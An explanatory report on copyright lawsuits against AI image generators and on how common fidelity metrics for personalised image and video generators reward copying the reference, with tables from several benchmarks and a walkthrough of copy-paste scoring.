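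US law shields websites from damages for copyrighted material that users store on them, if the site removes the material after a valid notice and meets other conditions. This could cover LoRA files that users upload, but it is doubtful whether it also covers pictures that the site's own generator produces with those files.

A copyright owner may also sue a company for contributing to its users' infringement, but the US Supreme Court made this much harder in March 2026 with *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers pirated music. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the owner now has to show that the provider intended infringement, either because it "affirmatively" induced it or because it "sold a service tailored to infringement". A general image generator does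 not easily fit either description, though a LoRA file for generating only one studio's heroine fits the second much better.

Courts may look at individual features instead of the whole product. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* describes a ruling that let a contributory infringement claim against NVIDIA proceed. The company's AI toolkit was general-purpose, but the plaintiffs alleged that it contained scripts for downloading a dataset that included their books. By the same reasoning, a button labelled with a character's name would be riskier for a service than an empty prompt box.

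### The lawsuits

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025), they called it a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies and argued that it could have stopped the copying at any time. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* describes one of their exhibits, in which the prompt "Superhero fight scene" produced a protected character. The studios also complain that Midjourney displayed such pictures on its public "Explore" page to attract customers. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit, which the court joined with the first in November 2025, according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*.

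Midjourney argues that training is fair use and that its users are responsible for what they make. According to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025), the company also argues in its answer that its terms forbid infringement, that it cannot tell which users have a lawful reason to draw a known character, and that the studios should have sent takedown notices. The last point is the weakest, because a notice removes one picture but doesn't stop the model from producing another.

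In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to dismiss the contributory infringement claim, relying on *Cox*. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that *Cox* still allows claims of intentionally promoting infringement. By mid-October the judge had not ruled. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the direct infringement claims will remain.

Meanwhile the two sides are exchanging evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) describes an order of 29 September. Midjourney must hand over a complete copy of the pictures and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, along with captions and any embeddings it kept. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. The studios should therefore be able to check whether a particular film still was in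 the training set.

The outputs are harder to handle. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* suggests that the studios may have to litigate each allegedly infringing picture separately, because similarity and context differ each time. The case involves tens of millions of prompts, so the parties have been working out how to sample them.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a British case about the model Stable Diffusion, Getty dropped its main claims about training and outputs during the trial. It had little evidence that the training took place in Britain, and Stability had blocked the prompts in question. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that the model was not an "infringing copy", because its weights do not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about watermarks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't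 address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the copyright ruling to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal also matters for LoRA files, because a file trained on four drawings may return something close to one of them, which makes it harder to argue that the file does not store the drawings.

A court in Munich decided the other way a week after the High Court, holding that OpenAI's language models contained memorised copies of song lyrics. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court has since suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its chatbot Gemini. Both cases concern text, and the adviser's opinion does not bind the court, but neither supports a company's claim that only the user is responsible.

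### Fair use, fan art and licences

US courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the original's market. Midjourney's *Defendant's Answer to Complaint* (2025) relies on the first. It cites two rulings from June 2025 in which judges described AI training as "highly" and "spectacularly" transformative. Both cases involved books, however, and in the "spectacularly" case the plaintiffs did not allege that the model gave users infringing copies. The studios suing Midjourney do allege this, and they include pictures to support the claim.

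Other decisions favour the owners. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a US appeals court upheld a ruling against a smaller rival that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing research tool. That tool searched for existing text and did not generate pictures, so the ruling offers only indirect guidance for Midjourney.

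The US Copyright Office's first report on AI, published in July 2024, covered digital replicas and recommended a federal law against unauthorised imitations of real people. Its second, from January 2025, concluded that a prompt alone does not normally make the user the author of the picture. A user who uploads their own drawing can keep protection for whatever parts of it remain visible in the result, which matters to illustrators who use personalised generators on their own characters.

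The third report, on training, appeared in a pre-publication version in May 2025 and does not bind the courts. The Office concluded that some training will be fair use and some will not. Commercial use of huge numbers of works to make competing content is among the hardest to defend, especially if the company obtained the works illegally. Effective limits on infringing outputs help the company's case. The Office also thought that weights may count as copies where a model has memorised a work, which is closer to the Munich ruling than to the British one.

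If limits on outputs matter, it also matters how hard the studios had to work to get around them. Tushnet, a copyright scholar, regrets in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) that a June order makes this difficult to find out. The court let the studios withhold prompts they had tried but not used in their complaints, since these would reveal their lawyers' thinking. Without those prompts, a reader can't tell whether a complaint's accurate images of Darth Vader took ten attempts or ten thousand. The order does not stop Midjourney from searching its own records for the studios' prompts.

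The same order requires the studios to show where they approved consumer AI pictures of the characters in the case, because such approvals are relevant to market harm. A licence is good evidence of a market. In December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced an agreement under which OpenAI's tools were to generate more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters, but not the actors' faces or voices. Even if a particular deal falls through, such agreements make it harder for an unlicensed competitor to argue that its pictures cause the owner no financial harm.

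Fan art is the most sympathetic defence of reproducing copyrighted characters. People have always drawn characters they love, owners mostly tolerate it, and much of it is parody or comment that the law protects. An automatic ban on every picture of Batman would block counterfeit T-shirts, but also a child's birthday card and a cartoonist's joke about billionaires. Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, also argues that nobody infringes "before you're done painting", since the user may change the generated picture before using it.

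Rights holders answer that they are suing the company, not the fan. Videomaker's *Midjourney responds to Disney and Universal's AI copyright lawsuit* quotes Disney's chief lawyer, Horacio Gutierrez, as saying that "piracy is piracy", whether or not an AI company does it. Midjourney sells subscriptions and can supply images to millions of strangers, which one fan drawing by hand cannot do. The rights holders' argument seems right about the company, because a fan's good reasons for making one drawing don't justify a business selling the ability to make all of them. Those reasons do justify treating private fan art more leniently than merchandise.

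### Whether a machine can judge infringement

A company that handles millions of pictures a day would like software to decide which ones infringe. *AMCR* (2025) proposes computing the similarity between a generated picture and the protected one, and declaring infringement if the score passes a threshold. In *CopyJudge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) also use a threshold but try to follow the steps a court would take.

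The system first uses a vision-language model to break both pictures down into elements such as composition, theme and colour. A second model removes whatever copyright does not protect, such as common motifs. Three copies of GPT-4o then score the remaining similarity from 0 to 1, read each other's reasons, and revise their scores for up to five rounds. A final model gives the verdict. The procedure comes from disputes over software, so it differs slightly from the test a Californian jury would apply to a cartoon.

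Liu and colleagues tested it on pictures of ten cartoon characters and ten artworks, and on 4,000 pairs of pictures from the D-Rep dataset, which people had scored for similarity from 0 to 5. They counted a score of 4 or more as infringement.

| Accuracy, per cent | Cartoons | Artworks | D-Rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 51.67 | 50.00 | 27.42 |
| SSCD, a copy detector | 58.33 | 90.00 | 43.65 |
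| PDF-Emb, trained on D-Rep | 61.67 | 81.67 | 79.90 |
| CopyJudge | 91.67 | 93.33 | 75.67 |

SSCD did well on artworks and badly on cartoons, probably because a copied painting keeps its composition while a character can appear in any pose. CopyJudge did well on both, though it was tested on only 60 cartoon pictures, of which it classified 55 correctly. The researchers had chosen the infringing and non-infringing examples themselves, which tends to leave out doubtful cases.

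The D-Rep result is less impressive than it looks. The scores of the weakest methods imply that only about 27 per cent of the pairs counted as infringing, so a system that always answered "no" would have been right about 73 per cent of the time. On a sample of 200 pairs, the full system scored 78.5 per cent, only slightly more than the 73.7 per cent scored by a single model without the legal steps or the debate. The people who scored D-Rep were rating similarity, so a system that agrees with them would not necessarily agree with a court.

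*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit in an automated judge of written works under EU law. The judge was reliable when two texts were very similar or very different, but less reliable on characters and pastiche, where human experts also disagree. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) used human evaluators because vision-language models raise false alarms and distance scores miss obvious copies.

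A better threshold would remove some of the errors. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) bases its threshold on how closely human artworks in the same style resemble each other. It flags an AI picture only if the picture is closer to an existing work than 99 per cent of those human works are to their nearest neighbours. This is fairer than a round number, but it still measures only resemblance.

Suppose a studio owns a cartoon badger with a patched yellow raincoat, and a service flags any picture whose cosine similarity to the official portrait exceeds 0.8. A user without a licence asks for the badger rowing across a lake at night, seen from behind, and sells the result as a poster. The picture scores 0.4 because the pose, colours and setting have all changed, so the service lets it through. Yet anyone who has seen the films recognises the raincoat, and the studio has a strong claim. The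 service then flags a second picture, which scores 0.98, although it is the official portrait, almost unaltered, on a poster that the studio itself ordered from a designer.

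## What the usual fidelity scores measure, and why they reward copying

Researchers who build personalised generators measure likeness much as the badger filter does, by computing how similar the new picture is to the original. They count a high score as success, though the filter uses it as a warning. By their usual scores, the almost unaltered portrait at 0.98 would be an excellent result.

### How the scores are computed

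Most papers on personalisation report CLIP-I and DINO scores, which measure how much the generated pictures resemble the subject, and a CLIP-T score, which measures how well they match the prompt.

To get CLIP-I, an evaluator runs all the reference images and generated pictures through CLIP, computes the cosine similarity of every reference with every generated picture, and takes the average. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026), a recent fine-tuning method, gives the formula for n reference images xᵢ and m generated pictures x̂ⱼ:

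CLIP-I = (1 / nm) · Σᵢ Σⱼ v(xᵢ) · v(x̂ⱼ)

Here v is a picture's CLIP embedding, scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. The DINO score uses the same formula with embeddings from the DINO network. Ruiz and colleagues introduced it because CLIP tends to miss details that captions leave out, whereas DINO learned without captions, by telling individual pictures apart. In one of their examples, a DreamBooth picture looks much more like the reference than a Textual Inversion picture does, but CLIP-I scored the Textual Inversion picture higher. DINO ranked the two correctly. Papers use different versions of both networks, so their scores may not be comparable.

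CLIP-T compares each generated picture with its prompt instead of with the reference image. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two, which CLIP can compute because it places text and pictures in the same space.

For people, evaluators usually add a face recogniser such as ArcFace. They crop the face from both pictures and take the cosine similarity of the two face embeddings. The result is the reference similarity, Sim(Ref).

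A newer approach uses a vision-language model to score the images. In the benchmark DreamBench++, GPT-4o compares the generated picture with the reference and rates how well it preserves the subject. Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues (2025), in *FINER-PERSONALIZATION RANK*, accept that these ratings agree with people's judgements better than embedding scores do, but they also show where the ratings fail. In their example, the reference is a beagle with a distinctive spot on its head. Two generated beagles lack the spot, but both CLIP and DreamBench++ still rate them highly.

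| Score | What it compares | Background | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-I | whole picture and reference | included | the prompt; differences between similar subjects |
| DINO | whole picture and reference | included | the prompt |
| Face similarity | the two cropped faces | left out | the prompt; body and clothes |
| CLIP-T | whole picture and prompt | included | whether it is the right subject |
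| DreamBench++ subject mark | whole picture and reference | included | the prompt, which has its own mark; often small markings |

Including the background makes some fidelity scores too high and others too low. Kilrain and colleagues show a generated zebra in nearly the same position and setting as the reference. Its CLIP and DINO similarities are almost perfect, although its stripes don't match the reference zebra's. They also show a generated car that is faithful to the reference but gets a low DINO score because it is in a different place.

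Some evaluators therefore remove the background before scoring. *EZIGen* (Duan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) does this with a segmentation model in its image-editing tests. This makes the score fairer to a subject in a new setting, but the score still depends on pose, expression and lighting. It can also raise the score of a generator that copies. If a generator pastes the woman's face from her passport photo onto a beach, the beach lowers an ordinary DINO score, but with the background removed, the pasted face matches the original almost exactly.

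### Why a paste scores highest

The argument that these scores reward copying is short, and easiest to follow with a single reference image:

1. CLIP-I, DINO and face similarity all compare the generated picture with the reference.
2. The reference compared with itself scores 1, and no picture can score more.
3. A new photograph of the same subject scores less than 1, because pose, light and setting also affect the embedding.
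4. A generator that returns the reference therefore beats one that draws the subject perfectly in a new pose, unless some other score counts against it.

The third step matters most. If a network gave every picture of the woman the same embedding, her laughing profile would score 1 too, and there would be no advantage in pasting. Existing networks are far from this. Ruiz and colleagues compared real photographs of the same subject with each other and found average scores of 0.774 on DINO and 0.885 on CLIP-I. They treat these figures as an upper bound and note that their best model comes close, at 0.696 and 0.812, but the bound holds only for a generator that makes new pictures.

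Having several references reduces the advantage of copying but doesn't remove it. Suppose there are four, as similar to each other as those real photographs were, and the generator returns one of them. The copy scores 1 against that reference and about 0.774 against each of the other three, so its DINO score is (1 + 3 × 0.774) / 4 = 0.83, still well above that of a genuine new photograph. In theory, a picture that matched the average of the four embeddings would score 0.91, but such a picture may not exist, while the generator can always return a copy.

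Li and colleagues warned in the appendix to their 2023 BLIP-Diffusion paper that a model that naively copies its training pictures gets high DINO and CLIP-I scores and a low CLIP-T score. An ordinary text-to-image model that has never seen the subject gets low DINO and CLIP-I scores and a high CLIP-T score. They advised reading the three scores together, and *Diffu-LoRA* repeated the advice in October 2026. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *VisualCloze* that the same problem affects artistic style, since a model that just copies the style reference scores 1.0 for similarity to it.

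### When a generated face beats a real photograph

The problem is easiest to see with faces because MultiID-Bench, a benchmark for pictures of one or more people, includes a second real photograph of each person. The generator receives only the first photograph, as its reference. Yuan reports the average similarities for the benchmark's single-person pictures.

The second photograph, a real one of the same person, scores 0.521 against the reference. Pictures from InstantID, the adapter that works from a face recognition embedding, score 0.734, so they resemble the reference photo more than a new photograph of the person does. The angle between embeddings is about 43 degrees for InstantID and 59 degrees for the real photograph.

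Some of InstantID's extra resemblance to the reference photo must come from things peculiar to that photo, such as its expression, angle or lighting. If the extra resemblance came only from capturing the person's identity very well, perhaps by exaggerating the features that a recogniser relies on, InstantID's pictures should also be unusually close to the second photograph. They score 0.464 against it, less than the reference photo's 0.521. These scores do not prove that InstantID copied any pixels, and the average does not show how many of the pictures are affected.

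Results like InstantID's are common. Of the 16 generators in Yuan's comparison, 12 score above 0.521 against the reference, including Yuan's own AnyPhoto at 0.600. A low score doesn't guarantee quality. FLUX.1 Kontext scores 0.408 against the reference but only 0.324 against the second photograph, so it copies less but also preserves the person's identity less well. A generator that drew people as faithfully as a camera would score about 0.52 against the reference, so a score far above that is reason to suspect copying.

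Scoring only against the unseen photograph would still reward copying. A generator that returned the reference unchanged would score 0.521, while the highest score among the 16 generators is InstantID's 0.464. Because copying would score highest on similarity to both the reference and the unseen photograph, the copy-paste score compares the two similarities.

The same thing happens with objects. Kilrain and colleagues found that real photographs of the same model of car have an average DINO similarity of only 0.434, because the cars are on different streets and face different ways. Pictures from Emu2, a general model that takes pictures as input, scored 0.754.

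### How well the scores agree with people

Researchers check automatic scores by correlating them with people's judgements of the same pictures, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Ruiz and colleagues found correlations with human preference of 0.32 for DINO and 0.27 for CLIP-I. They took this as support for DINO, but both figures are low.

In *VIEScore*, Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test in which three people rated each picture. For pictures of a single subject, CLIP-I correlated at 0.30 with the ratings of how well the picture matched the request, DINO at 0.42 and GPT-4o at 0.48. The raters' agreement with one another was only 0.48, so DINO did better than its number suggests. With several subjects in one picture, the raters agreed more (0.59), GPT-4o stayed at 0.45, and CLIP-I and DINO fell to 0.15 and 0.10. One embedding of a whole picture is a poor way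 to check two subjects at once. The single-subject results come from only four generators, and the multi-subject results from only three.

A higher correlation with human judgements would not necessarily make a score better at detecting copying. Ruiz and colleagues asked people which of two pictures "best reproduces the identity" of the reference item, and a pasted copy would meet that criterion perfectly. A score could therefore agree with those people every time and still favour the generator that copies. Ku and colleagues' raters also considered the prompt, so at least in principle they could mark down a solemn face copied from the reference when the prompt specified a laughing one.

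The way Ku and colleagues combine a vision-language model's marks is more promising. The model gives separate marks out of 10 for following the prompt, resembling the subject and looking natural and undistorted. The overall mark is

O = √(lowest consistency mark × lowest quality mark)

Suppose a paste gets 10 for resemblance, 2 for following the prompt and 9 for both aspects of quality. Its overall mark is √(2 × 9), or about 4.2. If the formula averaged the two consistency marks, resemblance and prompt-following, the overall mark would be about 7.3. Because the formula uses the lower mark instead, a generator cannot make up for ignoring the prompt by copying more closely.

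This works only if the model detects the failure. Ku and colleagues found that their models often missed small edits and sometimes treated the original and edited pictures as identical. GPT-4V also refused to judge pictures that resembled real people, so they had to discard those cases, which is a serious limitation for anyone testing portraits. GPT-4V and GPT-4o are now old, and current models may do better on both counts.

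### Ranking the picture against look-alikes

Kilrain and colleagues propose a stricter test of likeness, Finer-Personalization Rank, which measures whether the generated picture is closer to the right subject than to others that look very similar. In the animal version, the evaluator collects about ten photographs of each of ten zebras. A network trained to recognise individual animals then ranks all the photographs by similarity to a generated picture of one of the zebras. The score is 1 if all the photographs of that zebra come first, and a random order would score about 0.14.

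They ran the test on cows, zebras, tigers, leopards and giraffes, and also reported the usual scores. The averages over the five species show how much the usual scores can miss:

| | CLIP-I | DINO | DreamBench++ | Ranking | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.925 | 0.843 | 0.889 | 0.803 | – |
| IP-Adapter-Plus | 0.922 | 0.836 | 0.913 | 0.352 | 0.289 |
| DreamBooth | 0.848 | 0.759 | 0.702 | 0.536 | 0.326 |

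IP-Adapter-Plus, a more detailed version of IP-Adapter, scores about the same as real photographs on CLIP-I and DINO, and higher than them on DreamBench++. Yet its pictures are much less reliable than DreamBooth's for identifying the right animal. For zebras, its ranking score is 0.166, hardly better than chance. Kilrain and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that IP-Adapter-Plus often copied the reference's background almost exactly but changed the animal's markings.

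The ranking test exposes this kind of copying because the markings are wrong, but it fails when the generator copies the animal as well. Kilrain and colleagues show examples in which the generator edited the reference picture instead of drawing the animal from scratch, and these got almost perfect ranking scores. The gallery excludes the reference image, but this makes little difference because a zebra pasted from that photograph still has all the right stripes. Kilrain and colleagues therefore recommend using the test alongside a measure of prompt-following, and they chose CLIP-T.

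### When CLIP-T catches copying

Everyone who warns about copying therefore relies on CLIP-T, but the evidence for it is mixed. In each row below, the first figure in each pair is for the version or generator that copies more.

| Comparison | Likeness to the reference | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|
| EZIGen, subject added at every step / full method | DINO 0.762 / 0.718 | 0.286 / 0.316 |
| AnyPhoto, early version / full method, three or four people | Sim(Ref) 0.821 / 0.587 | 0.304 / 0.326 |
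| BLIP-Diffusion, frozen text encoder / standard | DINO 0.568 / 0.566 | 0.288 / 0.299 |
| DreamBooth, without / with prior preservation | DINO 0.712 / 0.684 | 0.306 / 0.308 |
| DreamO / AnyPhoto, one person | Sim(Ref) 0.694 / 0.600 | 0.322 / 0.315 |

The first three rows support the usual advice. Duan and colleagues describe "severe copy-paste effects" in a version of EZIGen that used the subject's features from the first step of generation, before the prompt had determined the composition. Of the versions they compared, it had the best DINO score and the worst CLIP-T score. When prompted for line art, Yuan's early version left what looked like a patch of photograph where the face should have been. In BLIP-Diffusion, freezing the text encoder produced pictures that copied the input and did not follow the prompt. Training a generator to maximise a likeness score can have the same effect. In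 *Powerful and Flexible* (2024), using DINO as a reward for DreamBooth raised DINO from 0.694 to 0.723 and lowered CLIP-T from 0.282 to 0.270.

CLIP-T works in such cases because the copying displaces something the prompt asked for that affects much of the picture, such as the setting or the style. Even then, the drops are small. Ku and colleagues note that the average score of any decent generator falls between about 0.25 and 0.35, which leaves little room to tell good from bad. Ruiz and colleagues consider a difference of about 0.05 meaningful to users, and every drop in the table is smaller than that. An evaluator who didn't know which version copied could easily dismiss the drops as noise.

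CLIP-T may also measure prompt-following poorly. On ordinary text-to-image pictures, Ku and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between this kind of score and human ratings of how well the picture matched the prompt. They tested only five generators, and CLIP-T may be better at spotting complete failures than at ranking good pictures. But it is a weak basis for the only safeguard against copying.

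In the DreamBooth row, CLIP-T hardly changes, although the version without the prior-preservation term overfits more. This may be partly because DreamBooth makes near-copies when a prompt resembles the original setting. If the reference shows a dog on grass and the prompt is "a dog on grass", a copy of the reference matches the prompt well.

The choice of prompts can hide copying too. Ruiz and colleagues wrote 25 prompts for each object in their benchmark, which many later papers adopted. Twenty put the object somewhere new, such as in the jungle or on a beach, and the other five change a property such as its colour. Prompts for animals also add accessories. None of these categories covers pose or expression. A generator could satisfy most of the object prompts by cutting the object out of the reference and pasting it onto a new background, and this should not lower its CLIP-T score.

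The usual scores are especially likely to reward copying in portraits. Suppose the woman with the passport photo asks for a picture of herself "laughing, in profile, under a red umbrella on a beach at sunset". The generator draws the beach, the sunset and the umbrella, but copies her solemn, front-facing expression from the passport photo. CLIP-T gives one number for the whole picture, so the well-drawn beach can outweigh the wrong expression and angle, which affect only a small area. The face similarity score is nearly perfect because the face is copied.

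The last row of the table fits this pattern. DreamO, a general customisation model, stays much closer to the reference photo than AnyPhoto does, though the two are about equally close to the unseen photo (0.454 and 0.448). DreamO's copy-paste score is 0.303, against 0.176 for AnyPhoto, yet its CLIP-T is higher. InstantID copies slightly more than DreamO and has the lowest CLIP-T of all 16 generators, 0.295. Someone who read face similarity beside CLIP-T, as the usual advice recommends, would suspect InstantID of copying but prefer DreamO to AnyPhoto on both scores.

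## How to test a generator for copying

The test that distinguished DreamO from AnyPhoto used a second photograph of each person, which neither generator had been given. Anyone who can collect such pairs of photographs can run this test on their own system. The arithmetic takes minutes, but carelessly chosen pictures or prompts can make the result meaningless.

### Choosing the pictures and the prompt

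The test needs at least two photographs of each subject that differ as much as possible in angle, expression, lighting and setting. The tester gives the generator one photograph as the reference image, keeps the other back as the target, and writes a prompt that describes the target. The tester then generates several images and compares each one with both photographs.

Suppose the woman with the passport photo also supplies a snapshot of herself laughing in profile under a red umbrella. The generator receives the passport photo and the words "laughing, in profile, under a red umbrella". If it draws her well, the result should resemble the snapshot at least about as much as it resembles the passport photo. If it copies the passport photo instead, the result will resemble that photo much more than the snapshot.

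The prompt has to mention what a copying generator would get wrong, which in portraits is mainly the expression and the angle of the head. Captions often leave these out. In *WithAnyone*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built MultiID-Bench, the benchmark on which Yuan compared 16 generators. They instructed their captioning model to describe clothing, gender, actions and posture, but did not mention facial expression. If the benchmark's prompts have the same gap, a generator may lose marks for producing a solemn face instead of a laughing one, even though the prompt didn't specify an expression.

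The target must also be new to the generator, which is hard to guarantee with famous people. Many of MultiID-Bench's pictures of three or four people come from television series. On these, GPT-4o's image generator scored 0.445 against the target, compared with 0.332 on pictures of two people. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had been trained on images from the series, and in one case it drew a character who was not in any of the references. Its copy-paste score was close to zero, as it should be for a model that can already recognise a face, and they treat this as support for the metric. That is reasonable, but results on faces the generator may have seen in training predict little about how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

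Volunteers are better test subjects than celebrities because they can supply photographs that have never been online and can agree to the test. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, collected their pictures by searching the web for celebrities' names.

### Calculating the copy-paste score

Each of MultiID-Bench's 435 test cases has a target picture of one to four people and a prompt that describes it. Xu and colleagues chose people who appear rarely in their dataset and kept them out of WithAnyone's training data. They average the similarities from three face recognition networks, which makes it harder for a generator to score well by fitting the quirks of one network. This is a risk because WithAnyone and AnyPhoto were both trained to raise an ArcFace score.

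The copy-paste score compares angles between embeddings:

CP = (angle from output to target − angle from output to reference) / (angle from target to reference)

The inverse cosine turns each similarity into an angle. On the benchmark's single-person pictures, the reference and the target have an average similarity of 0.521, which is an angle of 58.6 degrees. Yuan lists the other similarities needed for the calculation:

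| | Similarity to target | Angle | Similarity to reference | Angle | CP, calculated | CP, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 0.464 | 62.4° | 0.734 | 42.8° | 0.33 | 0.337 |
| WithAnyone | 0.460 | 62.6° | 0.578 | 54.7° | 0.14 | 0.144 |
| The reference, pasted | 0.521 | 58.6° | 1.000 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.999 |

For InstantID, the calculation is (62.4 − 42.8) / 58.6 = 0.33. The reported figures differ slightly, probably because the benchmark scores each face and then averages the results, while the table starts from average similarities.

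InstantID and WithAnyone produce faces almost equally similar to the target, so target similarity alone would barely separate them, and the pasted reference would still score higher than both. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) proposes R-FaceSim, which leaves out the reference and averages the similarity to other real photographs of the person. This is fairer than scoring against the reference, but it has the same weakness as target similarity.

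An experiment by Yuan shows the problem in a working generator. On pictures of three or four people, an early version of AnyPhoto that visibly pasted faces scored 0.494 against the target, while the finished version scored 0.424. The copy-paste score ranked them correctly, with 0.518 for the early version and 0.186 for the finished one.

The score always lies between −1 and 1 because any two of the angles between three arrows, like any two sides of a triangle, can never differ by more than the third. A score of 1 means the output matches the reference, and −1 means it matches the target. A third photograph of the same person would on average be equally far from both and score about 0, so 0 is a more realistic goal than −1. A generator that follows the prompt closely might score slightly below 0. On single-person pictures, all 16 generators score above 0, from 0.093 to 0.359.

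The zero point is only approximate. If the reference is a sharp frontal portrait and the target is a blurred profile, almost any clear picture of the person may be closer to the reference than to the target. A tester can check for this by scoring a third real photograph as if a generator had made it, and by repeating the test with the reference and target swapped.

### Where the copy-paste score misleads

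A generator can get a low copy-paste score by failing to draw the right person. A stranger's face is roughly 90 degrees from both the target and the reference photographs, so the two angles cancel out. The most basic version of AnyPhoto had a copy-paste score of 0.002, but its faces bore little resemblance to the person, with similarities of only 0.160 to the target and 0.161 to the reference.

MultiID-Bench therefore ranks copy-paste scores only among generators whose target similarity exceeds 0.40, or 0.35 for pictures of several people. This rule puts WithAnyone first on single-person pictures. Four general models have lower copy-paste scores but miss the threshold. OmniGen2, for example, has a copy-paste score of 0.142 and a target similarity of 0.365. Some threshold is necessary, but WithAnyone's developers chose this one, so the copy-paste and similarity scores are more informative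 than the rank.

Averages can also mislead. An average of 0.2 could mean that every picture leans slightly towards the reference, or that one picture in five is a direct copy and the rest show no copying. To users, these would be very different products. Reporting the share of pictures that score above some high value, such as 0.5, would distinguish the two cases.

The score is unstable when the two photographs are too alike, because it is calculated by dividing by the angle between them. A difference of 3 degrees adds 0.05 to the score when the photographs are 58.6 degrees apart, but 0.3 when they are 10 degrees apart.

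The score covers only the face. Xu and colleagues note that ArcFace leaves out many features such as hairstyle and accessories. A generator could copy the woman's hair, earrings and collar from the passport photo without raising its score much, so a person still has to check the pictures.

Xu and colleagues had ten people rank 230 sets of five generated pictures for copying and likeness. The copying rankings correlated with the copy-paste score at 0.44, and the likeness rankings with the similarity score at 0.33. The researchers had told the participants to rank a picture higher the more its expression, pose and lighting had changed. The study therefore supports the copy-paste score as a rough measure of visible repetition, but it doesn't establish how much repetition bothers users.

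A vision-language model is a poor substitute for the face recogniser here. Xu and colleagues also used OmniContext, a benchmark in which such a model, in this case Qwen2.5-VL, scores how consistent the subject is. The model gave FLUX.1 Kontext 8.60 out of 10 and InstantID 5.49, although InstantID's faces are much closer to the unseen photographs. They found that the scores depended more on pose, expression and background than on who the person was. Newer models may be better at this.

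For pictures of several people, MultiID-Bench adds a blending score for identity leakage, which is the average similarity between each generated face and the real faces of the other people in the picture. On pictures of two people, scores range from 0.075 for UniPortrait to 0.112 for OmniGen2. Two sisters would produce a high score even in a perfect picture, so it helps to also report how similar the real faces are to each other.

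The multi-person results call for some caution. The 230 sets in the user study included 100 single-person cases, 100 two-person cases and all the cases with three or four people, which implies only about 30 of the last kind. OmniGen's published figures for two people are also identical in every column to its figures for three or four people, which looks like a mistake in the table.

### Anchored evaluation

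Even with an unseen target, a generator can produce whatever composition the reference makes easiest. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) remove much of that freedom in *Beyond Copy-Paste*. In their anchored evaluation, the generator starts from partial information about a real target and has to complete it, using reference images for whatever is missing. They tested seven open video models that take pictures of a subject as input.

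They built two tests, which they call probes. The first, viewpoint control, uses 100 scanned objects, such as a teapot, a toy helicopter and a zebra figurine. The program takes one view of an object, uses the known depth of each pixel to turn it into a cloud of points, and renders that cloud along a 49-frame camera path to a new viewpoint. Surfaces that the first view did not show appear as holes. At every generation step, the program keeps the visible parts fixed and lets the model fill in the rest:

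frame = M · known pixels + (1 − M) · model's prediction

M is close to 1 where the pixels are known and close to 0 in the holes. The model also receives three reference images of the object from other angles. To fill the holes well, it must infer what the hidden side looks like from this viewpoint.

The second probe, degradation–recovery, uses 100 products from Amazon's website, each with a few photographs and a demonstration video, typically of somebody using the product, such as opening a backpack or operating an appliance. The program compresses the video and mixes it with noise, as in flow-matching training, at t = 0.972. This leaves only a faint trace of the original, roughly enough to fix the layout and movement. The model then has to restore the video using the photographs as references. Because the photographs show the product in a different place and often in a different state, the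 model can't succeed by pasting them in.

In both probes, the score is the similarity between the result and the real target, averaged over two embedding networks. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also ran the usual test on the same items, letting the models generate freely and scoring the results by their similarity to the reference.

| Model | Usual score | Recovery | Viewpoint | Copying gain |
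|---|---|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B | 0.739 | 0.762 | 0.816 | 0.104 |
| SkyReels-A2 | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.819 | 0.086 |
| Kaleido | 0.694 | 0.739 | 0.805 | 0.066 |
| Phantom-1.3B | 0.685 | 0.764 | 0.846 | 0.065 |
| VACE-1.3B | 0.666 | 0.720 | 0.821 | 0.065 |
| MAGREF | 0.644 | 0.745 | 0.806 | 0.062 |
| Phantom-14B | 0.633 | 0.784 | 0.849 | 0.053 |

Phantom-14B ranks last on the usual score but first on both probes. SkyReels-A2 ranks second on the usual score but second to last on recovery. *AnyID* (2026), which introduces a competing video model, also attributes SkyReels-A2's high subject consistency score to copy-paste.

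The last column comes from a further experiment. Wang and colleagues repeated each probe with references taken from the target itself, so that copying became a good strategy. The copying gain is the improvement this brings:

copying gain = score with references from the target − score with other references

The test changes only the references and keeps the target, the starting information and the scoring the same. The copying gain is how much a model benefits when the answer is among its references. Across the seven models, this gain has a correlation of 0.91 with the usual score, so models that do better on the usual score tend to have larger copying gains.

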